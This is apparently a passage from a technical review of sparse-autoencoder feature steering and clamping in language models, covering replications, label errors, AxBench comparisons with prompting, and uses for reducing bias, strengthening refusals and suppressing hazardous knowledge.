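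On the other models, too, pushing along feature directions does more damage than pushing along random ones. On Gemma, a joint push of three features at +200 caused 58.3% of practical replies to be flagged, against 1.7% for random directions of equal size. On Llama, the figures for a joint negative push were 20.8% and 0%. But a single Llama feature, pushed as far as the three together, reached 12.5% with a similar loss of word variety. The evidence therefore only partly establishes that features have an effect together that they don't have singly, though feature directions act differently from random ones on all three models.

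The positive clamp values in the grid also roughly test Anthropic's explanation for large clamp values. With all three Qwen features at +500, strongly philosophical words appeared in 32 of 36 practical replies. With only the philosophy feature clamped, they appeared in none of 45 replies at +500 and in 25 of 45 at +1,000. Doubling that feature's strength therefore made up for much, but not all, of the effect of clamping the other two. The text was badly degraded in both settings that produced these words, so the results are evidence only about vocabulary.

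### Damage that common checks miss

The usable range of clamp strengths depends on how researchers detect broken text. The checks common in steering research flag very short replies, many consecutive repeats of one word, and long runs of a single character. They don't flag text that stays roughly grammatical but keeps repeating the same few phrases. With the three Qwen features at +500, the checks flagged nothing, although word variety had fallen to 0.35 of its baseline.

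Another common measure is how unpredictable the steered text is to the unsteered model. It also tends to pass broken text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict, and to penalize a real change of voice, which is hard to predict. The replies in the contemplative voice scored 6.8 times the baseline. Replies from a different feature, which had degenerated into words separated by commas, scored only 1.3 times the baseline and passed.

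Measuring word variety detects both failures but misses some others. One of the unrelated trios had a higher variety score than its baseline, even though the loop checks flagged more than half its replies. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore advise against relying on a single check, and they acknowledge that no human raters have calibrated their thresholds.

The same problem prevents them from estimating how often a label hides a second behavior. They screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features with a rule fixed in advance and found only one candidate, the comma-separated text. The screen had little chance of finding a clean case, because any push strong enough to change Qwen's voice also degraded the text. The range of usable strengths is wider elsewhere. For example, a Llama feature at +10 brought its characteristic vocabulary into 50–80% of replies to practical requests, depending on the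 task, with no loss of variety.

### Repeating Anthropic's results on Llama

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features and labels written by another language model. They call their operation clamping, but a coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged, whereas clamping a feature to 0 would ablate it. Their coefficients are therefore not multiples of a feature's maximum activation, so a coefficient of 5 can't be compared with Anthropic's 5×.

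The basic results replicated. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on coffee-related text in English, German and Japanese, and was more active the more directly a sentence concerned coffee. At a coefficient of 2, the model completed a sentence about its favorite drink with coffee instead of a margarita. At −2, it dropped coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Steering also worked with more abstract features, including those for regret, lists and hypothetical phrasing, at coefficients of 5 to 15.

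Steering worked best in the middle layers of the model. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic output, and in late layers it had little effect. These are qualitative impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that Anthropic's choice of a middle layer helped its demonstrations.

The right strength varied by feature, and small changes could matter. Clamping a feature for coffee's effects on health led the model to coffee at a strength of 5 but to tea at 6, and by 8 its grammar was breaking down. With a tennis feature, the model's favorite sport changed from baseball to soccer at 1 and to tennis only at 2. The soccer answer is weak evidence of an odd response, because Ronge and colleagues fixed a single random seed and a slight push can change a random choice among sports. With a pigeon feature, the model's example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5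 and 10, and it never named a pigeon. That result is harder to explain as a random choice tipped by a slight push.

Other failures came from inaccurate labels. A late-layer feature labeled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers clamped it to −20, the model wrote about a funeral using "casket" instead of "coffin". This effect matched what activated the feature, but not its label. Similarly, a feature labeled as exposure to hazards or formative experiences also suppressed the word "exposure" in a sentence about photography.

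Whether a feature activated also depended on context, in ways its label did not describe. A feature labeled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even when the next word was "poison". Choosing a feature by its description would also have been hard, because layer 18 alone had five coffee features, and word lists written to match their descriptions could not tell them apart.

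Some features were far more active on the marker that opens a text than on any word, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Anthropic expressed clamp strength as a multiple of a feature's recorded maximum, so a clamp at 10× would be enormous relative to such a feature's activation on words.

Ronge and colleagues present selected examples and don't estimate how common the failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are cause for concern if steering is to serve as a safety control. This argument is reasonable for a control that has to work on features nobody has tested individually. It is weaker as an objection to using clamping in research, where researchers can examine a feature before relying on it.

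### Weak activations and the label

Strong clamps also don't test how a feature behaves at weaker activations. Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. In Aizi's view, naming a feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Anthropic's clamp at 10× can't resolve this objection, because it tests the strong end of the range, where the label already fits best.

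Templeton and colleagues had reported the pattern themselves. Among other explanations, they suggested that activation strength might express confidence, that the SAE might separate features imperfectly, or that the label might be slightly off. They were not very concerned, because the largest activations fit the label well and affect the model's behavior most.

For a single feature, this reply is correct but limited. Every activation multiplies the same direction, so a stronger one moves the vector further. But weak activations can be far more frequent, and their combined influence may not be small. Activation strength also doesn't determine which features matter on a given prompt, as the low correlation between activation and ablation effect showed. The reply therefore supports the label only for text on which the feature is strongly active, and the feature's role in other text remains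 uncertain.

Despite these objections, the random-direction control and the successful cases on Llama still support the claim that a feature's direction has a causal effect. The objections do weaken the inference from one successful clamp to a confirmed label, since the same direction may do something else at another strength, with the opposite sign or on an unrelated task. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend testing all three, along with neighboring features and random directions of equal size. They also advise against guessing in advance which sign will be informative, because their own rule for predicting this was right for only one of three models.

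## How well clamping controls a model's output

Clamping can show that a feature affects a model's output and still be a poor way to control that output. Someone who wants a model to mention bridges usually also wants a readable answer to their question, and could get both by asking for them in the prompt. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared SAE steering with prompting on the AxBench benchmark and found that SAE steering did far worse.

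### AxBench

AxBench tests ways of getting Gemma 2, an open model family from Google, to work a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Each concept is paired with an SAE feature that already carries that label. Another language model rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

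score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but if any rating is 0, the score is 0. A model therefore can't score well by ignoring the concept or by repeating it endlessly.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reprints the benchmark's scores for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The two columns give the scores for features from two layers of the model.

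| Method | How it works | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A second model writes an instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains an edit to the activations on examples of the concept | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the model's weights on such examples | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction that both detects and steers the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
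| Difference in means | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | Steers with the feature that carries the label | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The SAE's average score of 0.191 means that at least four in five answers got a zero on one of the ratings, because the lowest score above zero is 1.

Two aspects of the benchmark's design favor prompting. Gemma was trained to follow instructions, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, and the prompt states the concept directly. The benchmark also scores SAE steering against the feature's existing label. If that label is wrong, steering may produce the feature's normal effect and still score zero. The other methods work from the concept itself, so wrong labels don't affect their scores.

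*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) reports that the benchmark's creators also compared clamping with adding and found clamping less effective on Gemma.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues put much of the poor result down to the practice of choosing features by the texts that activate them. To measure a feature's effect on the output instead, they take the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most directly promotes. They find these by passing the direction through the model's final output step, as if it were a finished activation vector. Then they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," push the feature hard, and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the candidates for the next word. The output score is the change that the push makes in

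(1 − r/V) p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A score near 1 means that the push made one of the feature's own tokens almost certain. They also compute an input score, the share of a feature's most activating tokens that appear among the same 20.

Among 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in early layers had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third of the layers showed the reverse. A feature active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strongly amplifying it made the model write "school" over and over, as though continuing from "primary". Steering with a feature for hair, which had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, produced a passable sentence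 about a girl whose hair was a mess.

Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, even though Anthropic and others got their best-known results from those layers. A feature for an abstract subject may influence the output through later layers without making any particular next word likely, in which case the output score would miss it.

Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, and SAE steering then scored 0.546 on AxBench at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right compared with the benchmark's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. But their own run without selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, so selection itself improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

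They suggest that the rest may come from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. The way they combine ratings could matter as much. They average each rating over a concept's five test answers and then take the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench, as Jørgensen and Hansen describe it, scores each answer separately. Suppose one answer includes the concept in broken text (2 for concept, 2 for instruction, 0 for fluency) and another is fluent but ignores the concept (0, 2, 2). Each answer scores 0 separately, but averaging their ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the result, so the 0.470 at layer 31 isn't clearly better than ReFT-r1's 0.401, although Arad and colleagues rank it higher. Their filter also drops the concepts whose features look unpromising, while the other methods were tested on all of them.

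A later test found no benefit from the output score. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares filters on 500 pairs of concepts and features from layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, at levels of selection from keeping every pair to keeping very few. Its own filter, which uses interpretations of both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output, performed 23.2% better than no selection and 30.5% better than the output score. The output score therefore performed about 6% worse than no selection. Considering a feature's effects still helped in this test when the filter used interpretations of them instead of the output score.

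### Better labels and individual clamp values

Jørgensen and Hansen worked on the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, and looked for features whose frequency of activation in a post predicted one of its tags. They discarded rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. They clamped each feature at layer 17 or 32 of Gemma 2 9B and chose its clamp value by cross-validation, so the value used for each of 20 instructions came from results on other instructions.

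On several forums, the clamped model scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, but prompting still scored higher. The comparison with LoRA is limited because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on their own concepts. Tags such as "baseball" are also simple, and the prompted model scored higher with them too.

Their comparison with prompting is more informative because it used the same tags and instructions for both methods. Clamping scored nearly as high as prompting on the concept rating. The remaining gap is mostly in fluency and following the instruction, and the published examples show how clamping falls short. With an alcohol feature clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but then added a warning to drink responsibly. With a China feature clamped, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery,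 Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which got full marks for the concept and none for the instruction.

Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and for that reason think it less useful in production than in research, where a successful clamp is evidence that a label is right. They were surprised by how little the output score contributed, since features chosen only by what activated them steered nearly as well. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that input and output roles rarely coincide. One possible reason is that a tag describes a whole subject, whereas the input score compares individual tokens.

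The judge also made mistakes. It gave a "Spain" feature 0 for the concept although the model had written its code comment in Spanish, and it gave a "training" feature 0 although the model had drawn a house made from the word "hypertrophy". These errors make steering look worse than it is, though not by enough to explain the gap in fluency. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than a model did, but the trial showed no clear bias for or against a method.

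### The Eiffel Tower Llama

However, Jørgensen and Hansen didn't manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well. A few months earlier, Louapre, a researcher at Hugging Face, had tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude on the same model with a different monument.

Louapre chose a feature in layer 15, about halfway through the model, that was clearly active on mentions of the Eiffel Tower and had a highest recorded activation of 4.77. The first experiments used additive steering on 50 prompts. With a coefficient below 5, the model answered as usual. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, and its fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. Above 10, the output broke down into strings such as "E E E E E". The best coefficient was 8.5, which is 1.8 times the feature's highest recorded activation and slightly more than half the typical length of the activation vector at that layer.

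Even that value was a compromise between prompts. When Louapre asked the model who it was, a coefficient of 8 made it describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced gibberish. When Louapre asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 made the model mention the tower.

Anthropic's usual range of 5 to 10 times the feature's maximum would have meant a coefficient of about 24 to 48, but nearly all output above 20 was gibberish. Louapre could not explain the difference. In this Llama layer, the feature's maximum is about a third of the activation vector's length, so ten times the maximum is a change about three times as long as the vector. The same multiple could be a much smaller change in Claude 3 Sonnet, which may explain part of the difference.

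Louapre then compared the steered model with an unsteered one on 400 further prompts. The unsteered model's system prompt instructed it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The prompted model scored 1.67 out of 2 and the steered model 0.44. Steering halved fluency, from 1.55 to 0.78, and more than a quarter of the three-word sequences in the steered answers were repeats.

The average score of 0.44 combines answers that worked with answers that failed. The steered model's average ratings of 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency look mediocre but tolerable, and their harmonic mean is 1.0. The average score is much lower because at least 56% of the answers got a zero on one or more ratings, which made their overall score zero. Taking the harmonic mean before or after averaging across answers can therefore make a large difference in the comparison between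 Arad and colleagues and AxBench.

Switching from adding to clamping, still at 8.5, raised both the judge's concept rating and the count of the word "Eiffel" without harming the other ratings. Louapre had tuned 8.5 for adding, so the comparison should, if anything, have favored adding. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated words then improved fluency. AxBench left such a penalty out of its comparison because it doesn't resemble normal use.

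Steering several features at once helped very little. Louapre found 19 features for the tower across seven layers and tried two of them together, then eight, using an automated search for the best strengths. Fluency and instruction following improved a little, and mentions of the tower fell slightly. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were very noisy. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a similar pattern on three other tasks, where no method it tested improved consistently as the number of features grew. These results only weakly support Anthropic's suggestion that clamp values have to be large because researchers move one feature at a time. If that were the main reason, moving several related features together should have helped more.

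### Why clamping might beat adding

Louapre offers two explanations for the advantage of clamping but tested neither. One is that clamping prevents overshooting. Clamping and adding differ only where the feature is already active, which is rare in ordinary text (0.007% of tokens) but likely once the model is writing about the tower. If the feature is at 4, adding 8.5 raises it to 12.5, well within the range where the output broke down, while clamping sets it to 8.5. This explanation is plausible, but preventing overshooting should make the answers more fluent, and the improvement was in mentions of the tower.

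The arithmetic of an SAE clamp doesn't fit the other explanation, that the push activates "suppressor" features that counteract it and the clamp overcomes them. Because feature activations are never negative, clamping a feature to a value never pushes harder than adding that value. The clamp also can't block a response in later layers, which can affect layer 15 only through the words the model has already written.

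Another kind of clamp could push harder. If Louapre fixed the vector's component along the direction, as the steerkit library does, a token whose component was −3 would be pushed by 11.5 instead of 8.5. The article describes the operation only as clamping activations at a fixed value, but the code in its appendix performs addition, so it is unclear whether the result concerns clamping in the sense of replacing an SAE activation.

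Only two results directly compare clamping with adding, and they disagree. AxBench found that adding worked better across many concepts on Gemma, while Louapre found that clamping worked better for one concept on Llama. AxBench deserves more weight as a general guide because it covers far more concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen got good scores from clamping on Gemma, but they never tried adding the same features, so their results don't show which operation works better.

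### Bias, refusal and hazardous knowledge

Few people need a clamp that makes a model mention the same subject in every answer. Developers would have more use for one that made the model less biased or less willing to help with something dangerous, provided it didn't change the model's other behavior.

In October 2024, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic steered 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet and measured the effect on social bias and general ability. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the model is old, but they clearly show the limits of this kind of control. With steering factors between about −5 and 5, the model kept its general ability. Stronger steering in either direction reduced that ability, in some cases until the model was unusable. Within the −5 to 5 range, steering changed bias scores, but not always the intended ones. For example, a feature active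 on discussions of gender bias also affected age bias. A feature for neutrality did better, reducing bias in nine categories with little loss of ability.

These off-target effects matter more for control than for research. If clamping a gender bias feature also changes age bias, a researcher learns something from the change, but a developer who deploys the clamp has to find the new fault without any help from the feature's label.

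In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. This made the model better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training), including those spread over several turns of conversation. But the clamp was unconditional, so it also affected harmless requests, and the model's scores on general benchmarks fell, even on questions that had nothing to do with refusal.

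Conditional clamping limits that exposure. In *Don't Forget It!*, Khoriaty and colleagues found that it made Gemma 2 2B worse at answering dangerous questions while largely preserving its performance on harmless ones. The method is better suited to suppressing a behavior than to adding one the model would not otherwise show, because the features to suppress are already active on the dangerous text. How well it protects harmless text depends on how well the feature's activation distinguishes harmless text from dangerous text.

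Correcting a model's mistakes has proved harder still. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamped features associated with hazards to try to make the model flag cases it had missed. The clamps did not correct the errors, even though the model's activations distinguished hazardous cases almost perfectly. A feature can therefore carry the right information without being useful for controlling the output, which is much the same reason Arad and colleagues separate input features from output features.

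Companies have also tried to sell this kind of control. The interpretability company Goodfire announced SAEs for a much larger open model in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, and outside developers could steer the model through an API. Goodfire also presented new tools meant to make SAE steering easier and more reliable, and hoped they would lead to new products as well as research. It retired the SAE demo and the API in February 2026, but companies withdraw products for many reasons, so this is at most weak evidence about how well the steering worked.
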